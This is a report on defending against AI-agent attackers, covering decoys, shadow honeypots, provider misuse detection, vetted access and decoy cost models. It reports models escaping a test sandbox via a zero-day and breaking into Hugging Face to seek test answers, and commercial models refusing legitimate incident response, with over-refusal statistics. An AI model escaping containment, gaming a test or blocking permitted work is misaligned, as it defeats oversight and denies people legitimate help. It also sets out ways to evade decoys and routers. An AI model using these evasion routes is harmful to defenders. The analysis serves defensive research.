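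Even these traps can burden outsiders. Cracking files or passwords uses the computer the agent is running on, which may belong to another victim. When attackers use stolen keys to run models, as in the campaigns Cybernews described, the keys' owners pay the extra cost. But an endless set of folders puts little load on the computer. The defender can also limit the damage by closing the connection once the alert has reached someone who can respond.

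## Adaptive decoys and diversion to a shadow copy

Most of the traps described so far stay the same throughout an attack, so an agent that recognises one can go back to the real target. Researchers have tried two ways to prevent this. One is to keep extending the decoy while the agent explores it. The real target stays reachable, so this works only while the agent prefers the decoy. The other is to remove that choice by routing all of a visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the service once the operator is confident that the visitor is an attacker.

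### AgentSnare

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well fixed traps hold current agents. The researchers planted 13 texts, modelled on Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, on websites. The agents did not act on eight of them. The other five took up one or two extra steps before an agent returned to the real flaw. Some texts were unrelated to what the agent was trying at that moment, and the agent could quickly disprove others, for example by looking up a user account that did not exist.

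The test put Mantis at a disadvantage because Mantis normally sends its instruction only after an agent has broken into a decoy. Tracebit's fixed traps did far better than these decoys, perhaps because they sat among the passwords and files that the agents had to search anyway.

AgentSnare, which appeared in July 2026, gives the agent a whole simulated computer to explore. A proxy in front of the website adds clues to its pages and headers, all pointing to a maintenance login that needs no password. An agent that logs in reaches ShadowOS, a program that imitates a server's command line. Most of this server does not exist until the agent looks at it:

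1. The agent asks for something new, such as the contents of a settings file.
2. A small language model writes the file, based on the agent's earlier commands and a profile of the real site. The file might contain the address of an internal database and a login for it.
3. Ordinary code checks the result. It has to suit the command, agree with what the agent has already seen and contain no real secrets. It can reveal only things connected with the request, so a settings file may hold a password but not an unrelated route to administrator rights.
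4. If the file passes, ShadowOS records its contents. Later commands that involve the file get their answers from this record without the model, so a file that the agent deletes stays deleted.

The model has only four billion parameters. To train it, Wang and colleagues had a larger model play an attacker exploring a decoy. For each command, a second copy of the larger model proposed three answers, and the researchers simulated the attacker's next move four times after each answer. The answer that most often kept the attacker in the decoy became a training example. Repeating this produced 24,807 examples.

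The main test used 15 websites from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real, critical web flaws with an automatic grader. Four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3) attacked each site, making 60 pairings. Against each defence, a model had three attempts per site and up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Two other honeypots, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, used the same clues and login. In HoneyLLMd, a commercial model writes the replies.

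| Defence | Pairings in which the real site fell | Tool calls spent in the decoy | Claims of success that rested on decoy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 13 fixed texts | 29 of 60 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Cowrie | 19 of 60 | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| HoneyLLMd | 13 of 60 | 28.4% | 71.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 | 49.9% | 89.5% |

Even with AgentSnare, half of the tool calls went elsewhere, some of them to the real site. The last column suggests that the agents still failed because, in most cases, they thought they had already succeeded. Only 29 pairings were exploitable to begin with, so seeing no successes is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

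Both the trained model and the permanent record seem to help. Another attacker exploited six of the 15 sites without a defence and, again, none with AgentSnare. It exploited three when an untrained version of the small model was used, and four when the larger GPT-6 Luna wrote every reply without ShadowOS. These counts are too small to rank the variants with confidence.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker that expects deception. They ran Rouxii, the agent that Cordeiro and colleagues had given a list of known honeypot signs, on GPT-5.4. It spent about as much effort in the decoy as the unwarned GPT-5.4 agent had. It was more careful about claiming success, and 77.6% of its claims rested on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for the unwarned agent. No real site was compromised, but only three had been compromised without a defence. Rouxii's list was also written for Cowrie and two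 industrial honeypots, so this test is weak evidence of how ShadowOS would fare against an attacker who has studied it.

Such an attacker might recognize the decoy by its login. Every site in the test advertised the same maintenance address, and few real companies would publish a login that needs no password. A defender can vary the address, but an attacker can tell the agent to attack only the website and ignore any remote logins it finds. AgentSnare would then offer no protection, because it leaves the real flaw unfixed.

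Running the decoy takes little computing power. The small model uses about 8 GB of memory on one graphics card and answered a typical command in about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that using a leading commercial model instead would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per attack.

### AgentTrap

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, October 2026) also adapts the decoy to the attacker, but aims to obtain the key that the agent uses to pay for its model. The system gives a web application extra URLs that no ordinary page links to but that an agent is likely to find while exploring. When an agent sends a request to one, a language model writes a reply that fits the real application. If the agent keeps probing, the replies contain stronger hints of a flaw. Eventually the decoy claims that privileged access requires an API key, and a careless agent fetches its own key and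 sends it.

The test application had one real flaw, an SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to the database through ordinary input. Eight attack agents each ran on two models, three times per setting.

| Agents and models | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentTrap | Keys captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
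| CAI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| pentestagent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| pentestagent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three other agents, DeepSeek models | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Three agents, Claude models | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| All | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

The averages combine very different results for different agents. All nine captured keys came from CAI and pentestagent, whose successful attacks fell from 11 of 12 to five. The other six agents' successful attacks fell only from 35 of 36 to 33. Three runs per setting is also a small sample, so an agent that gives up its key in all three could have a true capture rate as low as 29%.

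Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. No agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models, so the harness may also have contributed. Strix, one of the DeepSeek agents, resisted because it runs its attack tools in a sandbox that cannot reach the key, a design any attacker can copy. CAI's instructions already tell the model to check replies for malicious content, but that warning was not enough.

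A defender who used a captured key would face the legal problems of striking back, and the key might belong to another victim. Reporting the key to its issuer seems safer, since the issuer can cancel it.

### Shadow honeypots and honey-patches

In both systems the agent can always go back to the real flaw. The alternative, moving the attacker to a copy, is more than 20 years old. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to use sensitive attack detectors without turning away the legitimate users they wrongly flag. The system sends each suspicious request to a "shadow", a second version of the program that shares the real one's data but checks its memory use much more strictly. If the request writes outside its allotted memory, the shadow stops it, undoes its changes and updates a filter to block similar requests. Otherwise,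 the user gets the correct answer slightly later.

A false alarm therefore does little harm. The strict checks slowed the web server Apache by about 20%, but only flagged requests went through them. The prototype detected only memory errors, and it could not undo changes that a request had already made on another machine.

Honey-patches, which Araujo, Hamlen and colleagues introduced in 2014, use a known flaw as the detector. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* explains them with a program that reads an item from a list. Suppose the list has ten items and an attacker asks for number 5,000:

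- The flawed program reads whatever happens to be at that place in memory.
- A patched program checks the number first and stops.
- A honey-patched program makes the same check, but then moves the connection to an isolated decoy and carries out the read there.

Ordinary users have little reason to ask for item 5,000, so there should be few false alarms. But the defender has to know about the flaw, so a honey-patch cannot catch a zero-day exploit.

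### Planning a honeypot from the source code

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defense that tries to divert attackers when the defender doesn't know the flaw. A language model reads the application's code and predicts where an attack is likely.

Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents plan the decoys before the application goes live. The first reads the code and settings, sends requests to a test copy, and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, with the type of attack it expects at each. The second sees only this list and a description of the application. It designs decoy pages, fake addresses, planted credentials, hints that lead to them, and rules for detecting attacks. Automatic checks reject unsuitable items, such as a decoy page whose address already exists on the real site. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and cost $2.00 to $2.40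 for a typical application.

After that, the basic version needs no language model. A router, which is ordinary code, assigns each client one of three states:

| State | What puts a client there | Where its requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every client starts here | The real application |
| Suspect | A request that contains a known attack pattern, or five "page not found" replies within 20 requests | The real application |
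| Confirmed | Use of a planted credential, a visit to a decoy page or fake address, or an attack pattern aimed at one of the most likely places on the list | The shadow copy |

The router sends the request that confirms a client, and everything the client sends afterwards, to the copy. A client never moves back to an earlier state. The copy is a working clone of the application with the same flaws, but it has its own network and storage and a fake secret. The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds.

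An augmented version adds a model that places new bait on the copy during the attack. It also has stricter rules. For instance, a suspect client becomes confirmed on its 20th request or when it tries a particularly sensitive function without logging in.

### Results on the real application and the copy

Roh and colleagues first tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 40 critical flaws in CVE-Bench. They then used ARTEX, the tool from the campaigns that Cybernews described, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to attack the same 40 applications and 20 new ones. They gave the attackers only the application's address and eight possible goals, such as reading a secret file or running code, and instructed them to distrust convenient shortcuts. Each attacker had one counted run for each combination of application and defence.

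| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, basic plan | Exploit worked only on the copy, basic plan | Real application compromised, augmented | Exploit worked only on the copy, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded | 1 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
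| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 CVE-Bench runs with the basic plan were valid. Two applications failed to start, and in seven runs the agent broke the rules by using a web tool. Excluding those seven runs does not explain why ARTEX had no successes, because it did not compromise the real application in any of them either. Among the 30 tasks with valid runs both with and without the defence, ARTEX compromised 15 applications only when the defence was absent, and none only when it was present. If the defence made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 16,000 times. Roh and colleagues also confirmed that the grader could recognise a successful attack on the real application.

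The result for Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence because the researchers had developed the defence on these same tasks, using what they had seen of this attacker, and the same model planned the defence. The new tasks avoid the first problem, but they use published flaws from 2017 to 2023, which the planning model may have seen in its training data.

The augmented version may not be worth its extra cost, a median of $1.80 to $1.90 per attack. It reduced compromises by Opus 4.8 from five to one, but that difference could be due to chance, and there was no room for improvement against ARTEX.

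### Why this is diversion and not prevention

With the defence, ARTEX's exploits worked about as often as before but hit the shadow copy. If the decoys had only confused ARTEX, fewer of its exploits would have worked at all. On the 30 CVE-Bench tasks with valid runs in both conditions, five exploits worked only without the defence and three only with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the new tasks, 12 exploits worked with the basic plan and 15 without it.

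Diversion leaves the flaw in place, and the attacker may now have an exploit for it, tested on a faithful copy. The attacker could then return under a new identity and send only that exploit. If the planning agent listed the flawed part of the application, the router should send the exploit to the copy again. But the agent listed it in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. In the other 17, a client that sent the exploit straight away might only become a suspect, and suspects still reach the real application. In the tests, ARTEX always revealed itself by exploring first, which an attacker with a finished exploit would not need to do.

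Diversion also lets the operator record the exploit as it runs on the copy, work out which flaw it uses and patch the real application before the attacker comes back. ARTEX kept attacking the copy until its time ran out, which in a typical run on the new tasks was about 25 minutes after the router had confirmed it as an attacker.

In 30 of 110 valid runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine. In five of those, it correctly identified another item as a decoy in the same report. In one, it dismissed a leaked administrator password because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

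Roh and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of blocking a confirmed client. Blocking would probably have protected the real application just as well in these tests, since the router would have made the same decisions. However, a blocked attacker notices at once and can try again from elsewhere.

### Requests that arrive before confirmation

The router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs with the basic plan, attack requests reached the real application before the router confirmed ARTEX. There were seven in one run and four in the other, and none worked.

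This gap matters more the sooner the attacker sends the exploit. Suppose each request has a one-in-five chance of confirming the client. An exploit sent as the 20th request reaches the real application about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), but one sent as the third request reaches it 51% of the time (0.8³). The exploits that Roh and colleagues wrote to check their new tasks needed a median of 2.5 requests for the easy flaws, 3 for the medium ones and 9.5 for the hard ones. An attacker who has already searched a downloaded copy of the software, as is possible with PHP, could therefore finish before the router has collected much evidence.

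### Attackers who change identity

The router in these tests did not have to distinguish the attacker from other clients, because all of the attacker's requests arrived through one entrance and all other requests through another. Roh and colleagues call this their most exposed assumption. A real router would have to recognise a client by its network address or login session, and an attacker who changed either would be treated as a normal client again.

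Attackers' agents can already do this without human help. One such multi-agent system compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

Changing IP address works better against some detection rules than others. If a rule marks an address as suspect after five "page not found" replies, an agent can avoid suspicion by switching addresses after every fourth. But using a planted credential or visiting a decoy page confirms the agent as an attacker, whatever its address. Operators can also make addresses harder to fake. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, a blocked attacker put a different address in its request header, but the gateway still refused the request because it checked only the address of the actual connection.

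An attacker with two identities can also compare the copy with the real application. If the agent creates an account before the router diverts the agent to the copy, the account may be missing there. Anagnostakis and colleagues avoided such differences by having the shadow share the real program's data, but this is unsafe when an attacker is allowed to take over the copy. The copy may also contain smaller clues. In seven runs, ARTEX gained control of the copy and found internal names that marked it as separate from the original, though it does not seem to have understood them.

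### Running a copy that attackers can take over

The router used only about 50 MB of memory, but each protected application needs a second, isolated installation. The copies were easy to make in the tests because each application was a single service. A bank or an online shop would have to copy several connected systems and fill them with invented customer data, because real data on the copy would be exposed to every diverted attacker.

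The copy must also be isolated from all other systems, because an attacker whose exploit works there may control it completely. Simpler decoys also carry risks. Cordeiro and colleagues found that one malformed message makes the industrial honeypot Conpot stop answering. Its ports still appear open and its log shows nothing, so the operator may not realise that it has failed. They also found a way past the filter in Cowrie that should stop an intruder from using the honeypot to contact its own host. Only an unrelated error kept the request from going out. AgentSnare carries less of this risk because the agent's commands change a simulated computer rather than a real one.

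### Ordinary users on the wrong side

To check for false positives, Roh and colleagues had a program follow links on the real site after each defended run. In 115 of 117 ARTEX runs, the router left the program in the normal state. In the other two, the router marked it as a suspect but never confirmed the suspicion. Both cases involved an application whose broken links produced a series of "page not found" replies.

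This test was undemanding because the program did not log in, search or upload files, all of which could produce requests that look more like an attack. Zero wrong confirmations in 117 visits is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a site with 100,000 visitors would send 100 of them to the copy.

For those people, diversion could be worse than a block. A blocked customer sees an error and can call the company, but a diverted customer sees a site that seems to work, while any order or change of address goes to the copy instead of the business. A legitimate AI agent could be diverted too. Under Roh and colleagues' rules, the agent that tried the planted key in Ghifiardi's trial would have become a confirmed attacker, with no way back.

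Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release clients. The operator could also let the confirmation expire, as Ghifiardi's block does after 15 minutes, but then an attacker who suspects they are on the copy only has to wait.

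## Detection by the companies that run the models

Decoys and diversion work only on attackers who contact the defender's service. When someone uses a rented model to search a private copy of the software, the company that runs the model (the provider) may be the only outsider able to notice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a search. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to look for flaws in network appliances and security products. Their agents loaded a product's software into a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code, and worked through the output in thousands of calls. The agents then wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies of the product, revising each until it worked. The products' makers had no way of observing this work. One of these workflows produced more than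 a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

### What the provider can see and do

The provider can read the operator's instructions as well as the code and commands that make up the search. It can also measure how fast requests arrive and look for links between accounts. A target that fingerprints an agent from outside has access to much less information.

Providers search traffic to their models with classifiers, which score it for signs of misuse, and with probes, which check the model's internal activity. Human investigators follow up. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse found through automated safeguards and investigations, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. About two-thirds of the banned accounts had used AI to build attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the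 attacker risk model* (2026).

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days. A slow search for vulnerabilities could last longer than that unless something flags it early.

Once a provider suspects an attack, it can refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model, ban the account, or warn the victims and the authorities. A banned attacker keeps any exploit they already have, but the provider has seen it too and could tell the software's maker what to fix. In the case above, Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring. It says in general terms that it shared intelligence with industry partners, but doesn't say whether the makers of those products learned of the flaws.

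### How late providers notice

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented detection. A Chinese state-sponsored group built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude, which did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators presented the work as authorised defensive testing. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025.

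By then the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active during that time. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the full delay cannot be calculated.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It mostly leaves out how the company first noticed the hacking cases but records how far the attackers got.

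| Attacker | Main activity | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the exploit workflow | Espionage and exploit development | About 50 organisations targeted; student data and citizens' records taken |
| Suspected Russian state spies | Phishing and malware | Mail taken from at least eight organisations |
| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data theft and extortion | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company |
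| Lone French-speaking activist | Attacks on political parties and media | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

In all four cases, Anthropic stepped in after the attackers had done serious harm. These cases may make detection look slower than it usually is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones, which would not include an account banned on its first day. Detection can also depend on outsiders. Anthropic discovered one of the propaganda operations in the same report through a tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

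OpenAI has published similar reports. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop password stealers and a program for controlling victims' computers. The models refused requests with no legitimate use, which suggests they may have helped with more ambiguous ones. OpenAI found no sign at the time that its models were giving attackers new abilities. Its October 2026 report covered covert influence campaigns instead of hacking, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

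OpenAI was also slow to recognise an attack by its own models. In July 2026, it was testing their hacking ability in a sandbox, with their usual refusals reduced. According to SANS, the models escaped through a zero-day they found in the software that provided the sandbox's only network connection. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

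Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company discovered the intrusion itself while using language models to sort its security alerts. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI was running the models but needed the victim's help to recognise what they had done. A provider may, however, monitor paying customers more closely than its own experiments.

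### Fixing a flaw and exploiting it begin the same way

An attacker could give an agent the same one-paragraph instruction that Carlini and colleagues used. Attackers and maintainers also both want a proof of concept, which attackers build on and maintainers use to confirm the report. They differ in what they do next, which the provider often can't see.

The intent behind some requests is easier to judge. An agent that copies customer records from a company's live database is probably stealing them, though an authorised tester might take a small sample. Intent is hardest to judge when an agent searches a private copy of the software for vulnerabilities, which nobody but the provider can observe, because the search involves no victim's network and no stolen data.

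Knowing who a user is may not be enough to tell whether their work is legitimate either. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. One member of the group with the exploit workflow had interned at a security company and was applying for a job at another. In *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of the security group Cisco Talos told IT Brew that he found it hard to see how providers could support legitimate researchers while keeping criminals out.

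### Stronger models for vetted users

Providers have responded by offering different levels of access. Anthropic described the first versions of Fable and Mythos at launch as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for a small group of defenders. The current versions keep this split. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, as TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* explains.

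Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that when a Fable user asks for something sensitive, such as exploit code, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This limits the help an attacker gets but may not end it, since Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 undefended applications in Roh and colleagues' tests.

Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without verification through Claude Security, a tool that scans code repositories for flaws. The tool limits what the model does instead of who uses it, which suits a company that wants its own code checked. But a repository can hold anyone's code, so the provider still has to consider whether the customer owns it.

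OpenAI's counterpart is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company began to focus less on restricting its models and more on verifying their users. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The classifiers block fewer requests from approved users, but OpenAI still forbids these users to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. The company released GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users in April and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, and has since announced GPT-6 Cyber, the model that flagged the Linux kernel flaws.

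Vetting gives the provider someone to hold responsible and makes it harder for banned users to return. It also favours established firms, because a volunteer who maintains a small library may have no employer to vouch for them and no time to apply.

### Refusals during the Hugging Face response

Hugging Face's responders had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the attacker's commands and exploit code to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work.

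The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Agents using the model took hours to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false trails, work that Hugging Face would have expected to take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and Hugging Face's credentials in-house. The attacking models had been running with fewer restrictions than the ones the defenders had tried to use.

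Hugging Face says that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. SANS agrees, and warns that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute. Vetted access might have prevented the refusals, but only if the team already had it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

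### How often safeguards err

Published figures on wrongly blocked users are incomplete. Forrester cites Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 passed fewer than 5% of sessions to the older model, a figure that covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking. If the rate were exactly 5% and one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, the safeguards would act on 50,000 of every million sessions. At most 100 of those would involve an attacker, so at least 99.8% of the interventions would affect somebody else. Passing a request to a weaker model harms those people less than a ban would, which may be why Anthropic can tolerate so many false alarms.

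Fable 5.2 improved on this. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Webtekno describes the same figure as a drop in all interventions. Neither article gives a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that the safeguards acted on.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) measured how often safeguards let harmful requests through. In simulated attacks, the safeguards of GLM-5.3 failed between 64% and 100% of the time, while those on Claude stopped every attempt. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Real attackers can also keep trying after a fixed set of tests has ended. Those behind the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards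 for long enough to break into several organisations. Anthropic has since reported no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, but it can report only what it detects.

### Stolen and resold access

Monitoring accounts works less well when attackers use other people's accounts. The activist in the table searched public software packages for API keys that their owners had left exposed. For a month, a program rotated between the working keys, so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

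Cancelling a stolen key may also shut down the owner's business for a while. A provider that monitors use carefully could notice a change of behaviour, for instance if a key normally used to answer customers' questions about deliveries is suddenly used to scan networks. The change would be much harder to notice if the key belonged to a security company. Such a key might also carry vetted access, which gives providers a reason to keep checking how approved users behave after the identity check.

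Criminal brokers sell stolen keys to unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to Claude and other models, replacing each key as it runs out. The model provider sees the reseller's mixed traffic and may be unable to tell one customer from another. One group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model from the one they had paid for, then stole and sold their Anthropic logins.

Criminals also attack AI companies to get access to models. A Russian-speaking group tricked one company's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several providers, then used the same approach on about 30 AI companies in four days. The group was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

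### Models that no provider supervises

None of this monitoring applies to open-weight models, and their developers can't ban users or withdraw a released model. They can train a model to refuse, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it received.

Open-weight models are slightly weaker than the best closed ones. In October 2026, Barry compared the two in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

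The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar estimate in July, when its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so the later one doesn't mean the gap has widened again. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, on one AISI test of 70 tasks. Carlini and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their February search of open-source software. Matching it on short tasks doesn't guarantee the same success in a long search, but an attacker can now attempt such a search without any provider watching.

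Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its fixes before users receive them in an update. The model built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page, and the attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords. Building an exploit from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

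The lag does give defenders some time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and initially limited it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues consider both models strongly capable of building complete exploits on their own, though Epoch AI's estimate suggests GLM-5.3 may still be the weaker of the two. Restricting a new model therefore gives defenders a few months, and finding flaws in that time protects users only if maintainers fix them and users install the updates.

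## Whether defence can keep pace with AI-assisted search

Decoys can give defenders more time, as restricted access to new models does. How much time depends on how quickly AI search improves, because as searches take fewer resources, attackers can eventually waste some on decoys and still find real vulnerabilities.

### How long a decoy's advantage lasts

If decoys absorb a share β of an attacker's effort, only 1 − β is left for real flaws, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − β) times the original effort to search for them as much as before. With β = 0.4, near the middle of the range that Zhang and colleagues measured for RedHerring, the attacker needs about 1.67 times the original effort.

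If the cost of searching halves every *T* months, the same money buys 2^(*t*/*T*) times as much searching after *t* months. The attacker has caught up when this equals 1/(1 − β), which gives:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − β))

For β = 0.4, *t* is about 0.74*T*.

Published figures that could stand in for *T* measure AI models' ability rather than cost. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

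AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI counts tasks that a model completes 80% of the time within 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If a model can do twice as much with the same number of tokens, a given search should cost roughly half as much at the same price per token. This conversion is crude because longer tasks are usually harder.

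| Share of effort absorbed (β) | Budget needed to compensate | Time gained if *T* = 4.7 months | Time gained if *T* = 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 3.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 15.6 months | 18.9 months |

Even decoys that absorbed 90% of an attacker's effort would gain defenders less than two years. The true figures may be lower, because AISI found that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of the 4.7-month trend.

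For as long as the decoys absorb 40% of the attacker's effort, the attacker stays 3.5 months behind where they would otherwise be. But a flaw that is still in the program after that delay is as exposed as it was at the start, so the delay is useful only if somebody finds and fixes the flaw in the meantime.

A fixed set of decoys would take up a smaller share of a longer search, but the formula assumes that the share stays the same. If five decoys use up 1.2 hours of a three-hour search, an attacker who has finished with them needs 4.2 hours in total to do the original three hours of work, not the five hours that the formula gives. A three-day search would lose less than 2% of its time to the same decoys.

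The formula also doesn't account for attackers learning to expect decoys. When Zhang and colleagues warned a model about decoys, the share of its output spent on them fell from about half to about 30%, which would cut the time gained from 4.7 months to 2.4. Stronger models also resisted Tracebit's traps better.

A 40% loss of effort means 40% fewer findings only if findings rise in proportion to effort. When a search turns up the easy flaws first, as often happens, the attacker loses less than 40% of the findings but still needs 1.67 times the budget to recover them all. In other cases, extra money hardly helps, as with the code that Zhu and colleagues rewrote. That kind of defence could last until a better model appears.

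### Owners can search first

When searching for vulnerabilities takes less effort, the software's owners benefit too. They have the source code, know what the program is supposed to do, and can search a copy without decoys. If decoys absorb 40% of an attacker's effort, an owner with the same model and budget does 1.67 times as much useful searching as the attacker.

Some software owners already search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

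Decoys are also cheap to replace. Planning them typically cost $2.40 or less in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. At that price, a company could plan a new set every month for less than $30 a year per application, plus the work of checking and installing it. An attacker who had learned to recognise the old decoys would have to learn again, unless the new ones had the same telltale signs.

### One remaining flaw can be enough

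An owner has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and a search has a 20% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If decoys cut the chance of finding each flaw to 12%, the chance of finding at least one would still be 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%.

The same decoys help more in a program with few flaws. If the owner had already fixed 18 of the 20 flaws, the attacker's chance of finding one of the last two would be 36% without decoys and 23% with them. Decoys are therefore a poor substitute for finding and patching flaws, but could be a useful addition.

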